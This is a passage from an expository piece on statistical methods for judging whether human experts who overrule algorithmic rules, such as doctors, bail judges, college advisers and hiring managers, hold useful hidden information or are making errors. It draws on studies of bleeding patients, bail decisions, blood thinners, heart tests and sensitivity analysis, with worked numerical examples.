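The p-value also doesn't measure how much the doctors' information is worth. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, propose measuring this as the best average payoff an ideal decision-maker could get from the AI's predictions and the human decisions together, minus the best it could get from the AI's predictions alone.

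The 100 look-alike patients show how much the value of the doctors' decisions can differ from the strength of the evidence. Suppose an unnecessary stay counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed illness counts as 5. Without the doctors' decisions, every patient has the same 17% risk. Keeping everyone causes 83 units of harm and sending everyone home causes 85, so keeping everyone is the better option. Following the doctors leads to 2 unnecessary stays and 9 missed illnesses, which add up to 2 + 45 = 47 units, 36 fewer than keeping everyone.

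Now suppose that a missed illness counts as a loss of 10. Following the doctors gives a total loss of 2 + 90 = 92, and keeping everyone still gives 83. The best policy is to keep everyone whatever the doctors think, so their decisions now have no value, but the evidence that they had hidden information is as strong as before.

A positive result does not mean that the human should decide, because people with real information can still overrule a rule too often. Alur and colleagues also warn against treating a negative result on their test as a case for automation, since there may be other reasons to want a human in charge.

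### When the decision changes the outcome

Like the worked example, the test assumes that the decision does not affect the recorded outcome. The bleeding study only partly meets this condition. An admitted patient counted as having a bad outcome if a specialist treated the bleeding, while a patient sent home did so only by dying or by returning to the same hospital system with bleeding. If a patient's bleeding stopped by itself at home, the data show a good outcome, even if a specialist would have treated it. Alur and colleagues argue that their design greatly reduces the problem of selective labels, because the emergency doctor does not decide on treatment and the hospital could see who came back, but the criteria for a bad outcome were still stricter for patients at home.

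This difference in recording could make doctors look knowledgeable when they are not. Suppose doctors admit one patient at random from each of 88 pairs and send the other home, and exactly one patient in each pair would receive treatment if admitted. In about 44 pairs, they admit that patient, and the data show a success. In the other 44, they send that patient home. If the hospital learns of only 2 of these patients, the data show 44 successes and 2 failures. To explain the whole bleeding result this way, the great majority of such patients would have to go unrecorded, which is hard to believe of people with urgent bleeding. Even if only half of them came back or died, a split like 42 to 2 would be very unlikely if doctors chose at random. But the difference in recording may explain some of the doctors' apparent skill.

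In other settings, the decision is meant to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to college advisers at Georgia State University, who try to improve students' grades and keep them enrolled. One adviser learned that a student's medical condition made long walks impossible, and planned a timetable with classrooms close together. Schechtman and colleagues call an action expertly targeted if it helps the student, if the adviser chose it because of information that an algorithm would not have, and if the circumstances described by that information make the action more helpful.

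They proved that data on X, actions and outcomes alone can never establish this. An action and an outcome can be correlated because the action affects the outcome, because hidden information influences both, or for both reasons, and the data can look identical in all three cases. A positive result therefore means only that the action affected some students' outcomes, that hidden information influenced the advisers, or both.

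The direction of the result is also hard to interpret. An adviser who hears about a family emergency may call the student in and help a great deal, but the student may still end the term with lower grades than similar students who had no emergency, which makes the help look harmful. Schechtman and colleagues allowed for this by testing whether each action was associated with either better or worse outcomes.

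Five of the 20 kinds of action were significantly associated with student outcomes. Students whose advisers drew up a degree plan were more likely to have high grades, and those who got a recommended schedule were more likely to return the next term. Asking the student to make an appointment, correcting a schedule, and discussing problems with progress towards the degree were each associated with lower grades. It seems more likely that advisers were picking out students in trouble than that these actions lowered grades. The advisers' notes support this, as they often mention money problems, personal circumstances and how engaged a student was.

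These five kinds made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions, and from this Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were potentially expertly targeted. The figure is better read as a rough count of actions that might reflect expertise than as an estimate of how many did, because it includes every use of those five kinds of action, even routine ones.

A hidden factor may also influence the decision without the human having noticed anything useful. Students who already plan to return may be the ones who ask for a schedule, in which case the recommendation predicts their return but is little evidence of the adviser's judgement. Similarly, if one of the three hospitals in the bleeding data both admitted more patients and treated them more readily, pairs drawn from different hospitals would tend to favour the doctors. An evaluator can reduce this risk by pairing only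 patients from the same hospital, much as Schechtman and colleagues paired only students from the same semester.

Separating the effect of a decision from the reasons for it requires an estimate of the counterfactual outcome, and so further assumptions.

### Poor matches and rare deviations

The coin toss in step 3 is fair only if the two patients in a pair were equally likely to be admitted. Suppose one has slightly lower haemoglobin. Doctors are a little more likely to admit that patient, who is also a little more likely to need treatment. The doctors then seem to have information beyond the chart, even if they have only read the chart. The bias from each such pair is small, but it adds up over many pairs.

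Alur and colleagues proved a limit on how often this can cause a false alarm. Let ε be the largest amount by which any pair's true chance of a swap differs from one half, and let K be the number of shuffles. If the doctors have no hidden information, the chance of a p-value of α or less is at most:

α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1)

When all pairs match exactly, ε and the term in square brackets are both zero. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.001, that term is about 0.10. With an ε of 0.01, it is about 0.63, which makes the guarantee useless.

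The formula describes the worst case, but bad matching also causes false positives in practice. In one simulation, the expert's forecast and the outcome depended only on three recorded inputs and unrelated noise, so there was no hidden information to find. When Alur and colleagues forced all 500 cases into pairs, the test reported hidden information every time. In the bleeding study, the first 1,000 pairs all matched exactly on the nine inputs, but 265 of the full 1,808 did not. The row for 1,000 pairs is therefore stronger evidence than the last row, even though the last row has a larger number of informative pairs.

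Using fewer pairs gives better matches but makes real knowledge harder to detect. In another simulation, every pair was informative and the expert picked the right case with a fixed probability. The expert had to be right about 75% of the time with 25 pairs, or about 60% with 150, for the test to detect the expert's knowledge in 80% of runs. But informative pairs are scarce in real data. At the bleeding study's rate of 44 per 1,000 pairs, finding 150 would take about 3,400 pairs, or 6,800 patients.

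The test becomes weaker as deviations become rarer. If doctors almost always follow the rule, nearly every pair contains two identical decisions, leaving few pairs that the test can use. Schechtman and colleagues had the same problem with actions that advisers seldom took. The test would almost never detect a case like Meehl's broken leg. A negative result on rare deviations is therefore weak evidence that they were errors.

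### Groups that algorithms cannot tell apart

Exact matching quickly stops working as the number of inputs grows. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the nine inputs into 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. Matching on more of each patient's file would leave nearly every patient without a match.

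Alur, Raghavan and Shah therefore replaced identical records with a looser condition. They first choose a class of algorithms, such as one risk score, a few existing models, or all decision trees up to a certain size. A group of cases is indistinguishable if no algorithm in the class is much help in predicting how outcomes vary within the group. Formally, for every algorithm f in the class, the covariance of f(X) and Y within the group must lie between −α and α, where α is a small tolerance. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.) Patients in such a group may differ in many ways, as long as the differences don't help these algorithms predict the outcome.

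The method divides all cases into groups of this kind. Within each group, it fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the human's decision. If the decisions don't help predict the outcome in a group, the line is flat and they don't affect the prediction there.

The main theorem compares this line with every algorithm f in the class. Within each group, with error meaning mean squared error:

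error of the line + 4 × Cov(Y, D)² ≤ error of f + 2α

The best constant forecast for a group has an error equal to the variance of Y. An algorithm can reduce this error only if its forecasts covary with Y, and since that covariance is at most α, the reduction is at most 2α. The line reduces the error by Cov(Y, D)² divided by the variance of D. Because D lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the line reduces the error by at least 4 × Cov(Y, D)².

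The 100 patients form one such group, with α equal to zero because their inputs are identical. Forecasting 17% for everyone gives an error of 0.141. The covariance between being kept and falling ill is 0.08 − 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.063, so the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.016. The actual improvement is larger, at 0.044, because doctors keep only 10% of patients, which puts the variance of their decisions well below 1/4.

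A second theorem, for algorithms that give yes-or-no answers, turns the covariance into a test. If, in every group, some algorithm in the class accounted for everything the human's decisions reveal about the outcome, the covariance of Y and D could not exceed the square root of α/2 in any group. A larger covariance means the human contributed something the class could not. But the human might simply have read the same inputs better, so a larger covariance is weaker evidence of hidden information than a positive result on identical records.

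In one study, eight algorithms and three radiologists looked for collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays, and on average they did about equally well. All eight algorithms marked 148 of the X-rays as showing a collapsed lung. The radiologists' answers were still informative within this group. One radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the patients in it who did not have the condition. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no hidden information about the patients and were getting something from the images that the algorithms missed. The correct answers were set by the majority vote of five other radiologists, so the three may have had an advantage simply from reading X-rays in the same way.

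Letting the radiologists decide these 148 cases alone would not have helped much either, even though their answers contained information that the algorithms' answers lacked. The published rates correspond to 106 patients with a collapsed lung and 42 without. The algorithms answered yes every time and got 106 right. The radiologist who cleared 43% of the healthy patients also missed 17 of the sick ones, and got 107 right. Another radiologist got 97 right.

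In a second task, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried to get out of an escape room and guessed which groups had succeeded. An algorithm given 33 facts about each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time. The best set of human guessers was right 67.3% of the time. The human guesses still predicted success among photographs that small decision trees could not tell apart. In this task, people had more information than the algorithm because they saw the whole photograph. The extra information was in the record but not among the algorithm's inputs.

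For the bleeding patients, the 2024 study by Alur and colleagues used decision trees at most three levels deep, which produced 7 groups instead of 669. The doctors' decisions were still associated with outcomes within these groups, but adding them improved prediction only slightly. On 724 patients set aside for testing, the mean squared error fell from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference within the margin of error.

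Alur and colleagues then considered policies that treat each group in one of three ways: admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave the decision to the doctor. With 7 groups, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 such policies. One consults doctors for only a single group and automates 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of the patients with bad outcomes and 53.6% of the others, while the doctors had admitted 99.7% and 77.0%, respectively. For every 1,000 patients, the policy made about 136 fewer unnecessary admissions and missed about 10 more bad outcomes. The researchers caution that it may be unsuitable for real use because, under guidelines, an algorithmic rule should catch at least 99% of bad outcomes.

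The doctors' knowledge may also have contributed little to this policy. In the full sample, admitting every patient with a score above 2, without consulting a doctor, caught 97% of bad outcomes and admitted 57% of patients who had no bad outcome.

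## Comparing choices when only one outcome was observed

When a decision changes the outcome, or settles whether anyone records one, the evaluator has to estimate the counterfactual outcome.

Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, split the average outcome under a rule into two parts:

average outcome under the rule = (share of cases where human and rule agree) × (average outcome in those cases) + (share of deviations) × (average outcome the deviations would have had under the rule)

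The last term is the only one missing from the data. The comparison between the human and the rule depends entirely on that term, because their results are identical wherever they agree.

Simple ways of filling in the missing outcomes can favour either the human or the rule. Suppose 100 defendants have the same record. A judge releases 60 of them, of whom 6 offend, and detains the 40 who seemed hostile in court. A rule that uses only the record would release all 100. If the evaluator assumes that the 40 would have offended at the same 10% rate as the others, the estimated total under the rule is 10 offences. But if the judge was right about the hostility and 12 of the 40 would have offended, the true total is 18. In that case, the estimate makes the rule look better than it is because it ignores the judge's hidden information.

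Statisticians call the assumption behind this calculation ignorability:

Y(release), Y(detain) ⊥ D | X

The assumption is that among defendants with the same record, those the judge detained would have behaved like those the judge released. The swapping test examines a similar statement, but this one cannot be tested with the data because each defendant has only one observed outcome. A more detailed record makes the assumption more plausible but does not guarantee it. Jung and colleagues had 64 recorded features for each of 165,055 cases, and still warned that judges may respond to a defendant's demeanour, which was not in the data.

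An evaluator who treats missing outcomes as good ones favours the human instead. A detained defendant commits no offences outside jail, so a judge who detains everyone gets a perfect score. The same happens in medicine when an evaluator assumes that undiagnosed patients were healthy. If a doctor did not test someone who had the disease, the mistake is not recorded, and an AI that would have ordered the test is wrongly scored as having raised a false alarm.

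### Lenient and strict judges

Courts often assign cases to whichever judge is on duty. If this is close to random, a lenient judge and a strict judge see a similar mix of defendants, and an evaluator can use one judge's cases to check the other's decisions.

Suppose judges A and B each decide 100 cases, and count at most one offence per person.

| | Released | Offences |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 | 18 |
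| Judge B | 80 | 14 |
| Judge A, then the algorithm detains 10 more | 80 | 10 |

Comparing A with B directly is a poor way to measure skill, because B had fewer offences partly by detaining more people. So the evaluator has the algorithm rank the 90 people A released by risk, then removes the 10 ranked highest. The court knows how all 90 behaved, and 8 of those 10 offended. The remaining 80 people account for 10 offences, compared with 14 among the people B released. B's extra strictness therefore prevented 4 offences relative to A, while the algorithm would have prevented 8 at the same level of strictness.

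The method can only simulate stricter decisions than a lenient judge made. An evaluator who wanted to go from B's 80 releases to 90 would have to add people B had detained, whose outcomes are missing.

It also needs the two caseloads to be alike, because B's 14 offences are used to estimate how many there would have been if B had judged A's defendants. Suppose B sits at weekends and sees more dangerous people, and that A would have released 90 of them, who would have committed 23 offences. B's stricter choices then prevented 9 offences, more than the algorithm's 8. The evaluator can guard against this by comparing judges only within the same courthouse and on the same days of the week, and by checking that their defendants' recorded characteristics match. Random assignment also balances unrecorded characteristics, but only on average. With just 100 cases per judge, chance could easily produce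 a difference of 4 offences, so a real study has to pool many thousands of cases.

A may have used hidden information, such as something that happened in court, to choose the first 10 people to detain. The other 90 had already passed A's screening, so the 10 offences in the last row reflect A's judgement followed by the algorithm's. The algorithm alone might have released some of the people A detained.

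Suppose the algorithm would have released all 10 people A detained, and detained 20 of A's releases instead. If the second 10 of those 20 account for 3 more offences, the remaining 70 releases account for 7. The 10 people A detained could add anything from 0 to 10 offences, so the algorithm's total is between 7 and 17, a range that includes B's 14. The comparison shows that the algorithm was better than B at choosing whom else to detain, but not that a court could do without A.

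Kleinberg and colleagues used this method on the records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict risk from the outcomes of released defendants, then used it to make lenient judges' decisions stricter. The algorithm could match the stricter judges' reduction in crime, which here includes failing to appear in court, by jailing about half as many extra people. The extra people the stricter judges jailed came from all over the algorithm's risk ranking. If those judges had simply been less willing to take risks, the extra people should have been the ones ranked most dangerous.

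Judges also released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those they released failed to appear. These were the defendants the judges had considered safe enough to release, so whatever the judges had noticed about them was not enough to justify releasing them.

The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm makes all the decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. These estimates are less certain than the comparison of judges because they require estimating how some people whom the judges detained would have behaved if the algorithm had released them.

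The simulated gains included reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that a policy could achieve them while also reducing racial disparities. A concern with violence or racial disparities therefore does not explain why the judges did worse, though some other aim might.

### Estimating what the algorithm would do alone

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used near-random assignment to estimate the part that the comparison of A and B leaves unknown. They studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where an algorithm gives each defendant a risk score and recommends release or detention. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54%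 of those to detain.

The method uses extrapolation to estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm alone decided whom to release. Suppose the algorithm would release every defendant who scores below some cut-off. Suppose also that judges who release 80% of this group see misconduct in 8% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 9%. Extending the line to a judge who releases the whole group gives an estimate of 10%. If the group makes up three-quarters of all defendants, the evaluator can compare that 10% with the misconduct rate of a judge who releases three-quarters of defendants overall.

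Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate separates skill from caution. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in preferring to detain more people will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm when it detains the same share. A judge who knows more than the algorithm will have a lower rate, and a judge who adds mistakes will have a higher one.

The method assumes that the line continues in the same way beyond the most lenient judge. If even the most lenient judges were detaining a few people who were almost certain to offend, the misconduct rate would rise steeply at the end, and a straight line would make the algorithm look too good. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with straight lines, locally fitted lines, and a version that extrapolates only as far as the most lenient judge and sets bounds for the remaining defendants. Unlike some older methods,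 theirs does not require all judges to be equally good at predicting misconduct.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Roughly 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges overrode the algorithm no better than a random number generator would have.

The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only a defendant's risk of misconduct. Judges may have had other aims anyway, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for failures to appear, new crimes and violent crimes separately, weighted different kinds of misconduct by their social cost, and grouped defendants by race, age, education and charge. They found the same pattern in these analyses.

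They then tested whether the better judges had hidden information. They built a second algorithm to predict the judges' release decisions from the inputs that the judges shared with the original algorithm. This model captures only how a judge uses those inputs, so any gap between the judge and the model comes from something else. The better judges clearly outperformed their model, which suggests that they had useful information beyond the shared inputs. The worse judges did less well than theirs, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

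Some of that noise came from judges reacting to other defendants' cases. After one defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the worse judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct. In a survey, the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, which the algorithm did not use. An evaluator could ask a court to start recording these three factors.

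### Treatment effects from randomised trials

In the bail studies, detention rules out the outcome the court is trying to prevent, so the evaluator only has to estimate what happens after release. But when a doctor decides whether to prescribe a drug, the outcome is uncertain either way, so the evaluator needs to know the drug's effect on that kind of patient.

*Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) studies blood thinners for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Untreated patients have about a 5% risk of stroke each year. Blood thinners cut this by about two-thirds on average, but more than double the risk of major bleeding. The rule was based on the CHADS2 score, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. From 2006, guidelines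 recommended a blood thinner for patients who scored 2 or more, and allowed aspirin alone for most others.

The data covered about 113,000 newly diagnosed patients and nearly 5,800 physicians in the US veterans' health system from 2002 to 2013. Doctors may deviate from a guideline because they have never heard of it, so Abaluck and colleagues searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of the score and counted the doctor as aware from then on. After that mention, prescriptions fell by 4.9 percentage points for low-scoring patients and rose by 1.6 points for high-scoring ones. But aware doctors still deviated in more than 40% of cases.

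Comparing treated with untreated veterans would not show whether these deviations were mistakes, because doctors may have withheld the drug from patients who were frailer in ways the record does not show. Abaluck and colleagues turned to eight trials in which chance decided who received a blood thinner. Each trial patient also has only one observed outcome. But treated and untreated patients of the same kind differ only by chance, so the gap between their stroke rates estimates the drug's effect on that kind of patient:

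effect(x) = E[Y(drug) − Y(no drug) | X = x]

They estimated these effects with a causal forest, a machine-learning method for detecting how a treatment's effect varies with patients' characteristics. The forest could use details that the score ignores, such as blood pressure readings, weight and smoking. They then applied the estimates to the veterans and checked whether doctors gave the drug to the patients with the largest estimated benefit.

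The same number of prescriptions can prevent many more strokes if they go to different patients. In the latest version of the study, from November 2022, the drug reduced the yearly risk of stroke by about 3 percentage points for patients near the bottom of the range of benefit and 6 points for those near the top. Suppose the reduction is 3 points for half of 1,000 patients and 6 points for the other half. Treating 500 patients at random prevents 22.5 strokes a year on average, while treating the 500 who benefit most prevents 30. The number of bleeds should be about the same either way, since the trials gave no conclusive evidence that the drug's effect on bleeding varied between patients.

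The doctors chose patients about as well as a random rule would have. In the 2021 version, making every doctor aware of the score would prevent only 1% more strokes for each bleed caused. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest scores would prevent 18% more, and strictly following a refined guideline, based on all the reliable trial evidence about who benefits, would prevent 24% more.

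Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022) lowered these last two estimates to 14% and 22%. In the first version, from July 2020, Abaluck and colleagues had estimated that an optimal rule would prevent 47% more strokes without causing more bleeds. These large revisions suggest the exact figure depends heavily on how researchers model the trial data, although every version supports stricter adherence. The study is still a working paper. Abaluck's curriculum vitae (2026) lists a related paper with three of the same colleagues, *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, as submitted to a journal.

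### What the trial comparison assumes

One of the two key assumptions Abaluck and colleagues name is that the drug works for the veterans as it did for the people in the trials. To test this, they estimated the drug's effects from some of the trials and successfully predicted the results of the others. The veterans' average characteristics also fell within the range of the trials', and among untreated veterans, strokes were more common in those for whom the trials implied a larger benefit.

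These checks mostly concern strokes, and trial estimates of harm from bleeding could be harder to apply to patients outside the trials. Abaluck also lists a paper with Agha and Sachin Shah titled *Trials Avoid High Risk Patients and Underestimate Drug Harms*. If trials underestimate the harms of blood thinners, some of the doctors who withheld them from frail patients may have been right.

The other assumption is that doctors did not act on differences in the drug's effect that the characteristics recorded in the trials cannot predict. This is a very strong assumption for a study of deviations, because it rules out the most important kind of hidden information in advance. Abaluck and colleagues defend it partly by arguing that the trials recorded these characteristics because experts thought they might affect the drug's benefits and harms.

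They also checked it by adding details from the veterans' files that the trials lacked, including predictors of bleeding, of falls and of whether a patient would take the medicine as prescribed. If doctors had been withholding the drug for such reasons, these details should have helped explain who received it. They explained very little, and adding them did not change the other results. This makes several usual explanations for deviating less likely, but it cannot rule out something that a doctor noticed and nobody recorded, such as how unsteadily a patient walked.

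Patient refusal does not seem to account for the gap either. Abaluck and colleagues cite a study in which 93% of patients offered warfarin, the most common blood thinner, chose to take it. They also cite evidence that doctors overestimate the danger. In one survey, physicians estimated that warfarin causes bleeding in the brain more than ten times as often as research has found. Another study found that doctors changed their prescribing after another of their patients bled on the drug, much as the worse bail judges reacted to other defendants' crimes.

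### Following up the people who went untested

Sometimes the evaluator can find the missing outcome later. When a doctor does not test a patient for a heart attack, the hospital has no test result, but a serious case is likely to show up in the patient's records within weeks.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer used this approach in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022). They trained an algorithm to predict which emergency patients would be found to need treatment if tested, then followed what happened to patients whom it rated as high-risk but doctors had not tested.

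Suppose the algorithm gives each of 200 untested patients a 10% risk of having a heart attack or dying in the next month. If only 3 do, the doctors had probably seen something reassuring. If about 20 do, whatever the doctors saw was no reason to skip the test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that many high-risk patients whom doctors did not test later had serious heart problems or died. Doctors also tested many patients whom the algorithm rated as low-risk, with little benefit. Changing only the number of tests would therefore not have fixed the problem.

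Follow-up depends on later events being a fair substitute for the test result. A small heart attack may leave no trace in the records, and some patients will go to another hospital, so the doctors may look better than they were. They may look worse than they were if a patient dies of something no heart test would have found. Doctors can also have good reasons not to test a high-risk patient, such as when the patient is too frail for the operation a positive result would call for. That patient's later heart attack would confirm the algorithm's prediction without showing that the doctor should have ordered the test.

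Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore also compared emergency shifts that test more patients with shifts that test fewer, much like comparing lenient and strict judges. Patients arrive on one shift or another largely by chance. This comparison supported the same conclusions.

Employers rarely learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li compared managers instead. The firms they studied used a job test to rate applicants, but managers could choose someone with a lower rating over someone with a higher one. If managers did this because of what they had learned in interviews, those who did it more often should have hired better staff.

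As Angelova and colleagues summarise the result, managers who often overrode the test made worse hires overall. Comparing managers avoids guessing how rejected applicants would have performed, but the comparison is fair only if the managers had similar applicants and similar jobs to fill. A manager in a town with few good applicants might override the test more often and also hire worse people. Even with similar applicants, the result is about each manager's hires as a whole, and some of the individual overrides may have been excellent.

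### Why these studies found mostly error

Expert panels judged most of the doctors' exceptions to quality measures appropriate, and the bleeding study showed that emergency doctors had information their score did not include. The research on bail, blood thinners, heart tests and hiring found that deviations were mostly mistakes.

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. The bleeding study tested whether doctors had any information that the score lacked, while the bail and hiring studies measured whether people made better decisions overall by overruling the algorithm. The emergency doctors passed the first test even though they were less accurate than a simple cut-off.

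Averages also hide the people who do well. Angelova and colleagues found a 2.4-point average increase in misconduct, but a tenth of the judges beat the algorithm. An evaluator with enough cases should assess each decision-maker separately, and should expect that some who seem best in a small sample were lucky.

The choice of outcome also matters. A panel reading a chart can accept a patient's dislike of pills as a good reason for leaving out a drug, but a study that counts strokes and bleeds gives that reason no weight. This was less of a problem in the bail study because the law restricted what judges could consider, whereas a doctor may legitimately care about many things other than strokes.

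The rules also differed in how much of the record they used. A doctor can add information to a nine-item score just by reading the rest of the patient's file. The refined guideline for blood thinners and the New York bail algorithm used more of the record, so a human had less to add.

People can be right about a fact but misjudge its importance. A doctor who sees that a patient is frail has real information, but may greatly overestimate how likely a blood thinner is to cause bleeding in the brain. Experience does little to correct this. Abaluck and colleagues point out that a doctor typically sees too few patients to learn reliably who benefits most from a treatment. The doctor may also see a patient bleed after taking the drug, but can never identify the patient whose stroke it prevented.

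## Bounding how much hidden information could change the verdict

The studies of bail, blood thinners and heart tests all used more than a log of decisions, such as near-random assignment to judges, randomised trials or patients' later records. Many evaluators have only the log, which sometimes cannot show who was better informed, however many cases it contains.

Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, proves this with a small example. A decision-maker repeatedly chooses between a safe option, which always pays 2, and a risky one, which pays either 3 or 1. An adviser recommends one of the two each time. Both simply pick whichever option looks better on the information they have. The log looks like this:

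| Decision-maker | Adviser | Share of cases | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1/3 | 2 |
| Safe | Risky | 1/3 | 2 |
| Risky | Risky | 1/3 | 3 in four cases out of five, otherwise 1 |

Two opposite situations would produce exactly this log. In one, the adviser knows everything the decision-maker knows and more, and the risky option would have yielded 2.6 on average in the disputed third of cases. In the other, the decision-maker knows more, and the risky option would have yielded only 1.8. The decision-maker always chose the safe option in those cases, so nobody saw what the risky option would have yielded. A longer log would only give more precise estimates of the shares in the table.

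An AI that would have ordered a test the doctor skipped is in the adviser's position.

### When both sides want to win

Babichenko also asks what happens if both parties know that someone is judging them and care only about winning. The main example is a government and its opposition, but a hospital's doctors and a company hoping to replace them with its AI might behave the same way. One party knows everything the other knows, plus something useful. The judge awards points for each case and adds them up.

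If both parties choose at the same time, such a test can identify the better-informed one in the long run. With two options, the decision-maker gains the payoff in points when the choices match and loses the same amount when they differ, so the decision-maker tries to match the adviser and the adviser tries to avoid a match. The decision-maker can be sure of breaking even only by choosing each option with a probability inversely proportional to its expected payoff. A decision-maker who knows at least as much as the adviser can do this, and breaking even counts as a win. An adviser who knows more can use the decision-maker's mistakes to push the score below zero.

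Using a points contest to identify the better-informed party leads to bad decisions. Suppose both parties know that one option pays 9 and the other pays 1. A decision-maker who wants to win the contest will choose the better option only one time in ten, for an average payoff of 1.8. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no such contest can guarantee more than half of what good decisions would earn, which a coin toss would also guarantee. One way around this is to hold the contest only in increasingly rare rounds and reward good outcomes in all the others.

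If one party sees the other's choice before choosing, no points test works in general. The exception is when one option is safe, the other is risky, and the adviser goes first. A better-informed decision-maker can then take the risky option whenever the advice is wrong, even if the adviser recommended that option, in order to expose the bad advice. If the decision-maker goes first and mistakenly chooses the safe option, an adviser who knows this cannot prove it.

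Asking both the human and the AI to forecast outcomes as well would remove much of the difficulty. But most existing logs contain no forecasts, and they come from doctors who were trying to treat patients, not to compete with an AI. For those logs, the two-worlds example is the more relevant result.

### Putting a limit on hidden information

An evaluator who cannot tell whether the human deviations in the log reflect hidden information or error can still work out how much hidden information would change the verdict. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Jung and colleagues trace it back at least to 1959 work by Jerome Cornfield and others on smoking and lung cancer.

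Suppose doctors are deciding which patients to test for a disease. Among patients with the same record, the odds of being tested can differ between those who have the disease and those who don't by at most a factor of Γ, the sensitivity parameter. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance is odds of 3.) If Γ is 1, doctors test sick and healthy patients with the same record equally often, so they have no useful hidden information. If Γ is 2 and doctors test half of the healthy patients with some record, they test between one-third and two-thirds of the sick patients with that record.

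Γ limits who gets tested, but the evaluator wants to know how many untested patients have the disease. A table of 200 look-alike patients shows how the two are connected:

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 40 | 60 |
| Not tested | 25 | 75 |

The odds of being tested are 40/25 = 1.6 for the sick and 60/75 = 0.8 for the healthy, which differ by a factor of 2. The odds of disease are 40/60 among the tested and 25/75 among the untested, which also differ by a factor of 2. Both ratios equal (40 × 75)/(25 × 60), so they are always the same. A limit on one is therefore a limit on the other:

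(odds of disease if tested) / Γ ≤ odds of disease if not tested ≤ Γ × (odds of disease if tested)

Suppose doctors test 300 patients, a rule would also test 300, and they agree on 200. Of the other 100 patients the doctors tested, 30 had the disease. The rule would have tested a different 100, and nobody knows how many of them had the disease. Among tested patients with the same records as those 100, 40% had it.

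If the doctors had no hidden information, the rule would find 40 cases where the doctors found 30. With hidden information, the range depends on Γ:

| Γ | Cases among the rule's 100 | Compared with the doctors' 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 more |
| 1.25 | 35 to 45 | 5 to 15 more |
| 1.56 | 30 to 51 | equal to 21 more |
| 2 | 25 to 57 | 5 fewer to 27 more |
| 3 | 18 to 67 | 12 fewer to 37 more |

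At Γ = 2, the odds of 40/60 could fall to 1/3 (a rate of 25%) or rise to 4/3 (a rate of 57%). The verdict can flip once the odds fall to 30/70, the odds among the doctors' own 100, which happens when Γ reaches (40/60)/(30/70), or about 1.56.

Unlike confidence intervals, these ranges do not account for chance variation in counts as small as 30 out of 100, and they do not shrink as the log grows.

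The upper half of each range is possible only if the doctors more often tested the healthier of two look-alikes. An evaluator who thinks this implausible can narrow the range at Γ = 2 to 25–40 cases. But doctors may do this if they skip tests for patients too frail to treat, since frail patients may be more likely to have the disease.

### How large a Γ is plausible

Doctors do not need much insight to reach a Γ of 1.56. If they test half of the healthy patients with a given record, they reach it by testing 61% of the sick patients with that record.

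The emergency doctors in the bleeding study seem to have done far better than this. The 42-to-2 split in their informative pairs suggests that the odds of admission were about 21 times as high for a patient with a bad outcome as for a look-alike without one. The figure is rough, because it depends on just 2 pairs and the stricter criteria for a bad outcome at home may have inflated it. But an evaluator can hardly assume that Γ is below 1.56 when the record holds only nine facts about a patient, which leaves more room for hidden information than a fuller record would.

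The evaluator can also compare hidden information with recorded factors. Suppose chest pain triples the odds that doctors test a patient, among patients with otherwise identical records. If a single unrecorded sign affected doctors' decisions as strongly, Γ could be as high as 3, but only if every sick patient had the sign and no healthy patient did.

Most signs are less reliable. Suppose that 60% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones have the unrecorded sign, and that doctors test 75% of patients who have it and 50% of those who don't. They then test 65% of the sick and 57.5% of the healthy, which gives a Γ of only 1.37. Although this sign triples the odds of testing, it would not be enough to overturn the verdict.

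This comparison can make hidden information look weaker than it is. A doctor's impression that a patient looks ill may combine a dozen signs that aren't in the record. The comparison is most convincing when the record covers most of what doctors say they look for.

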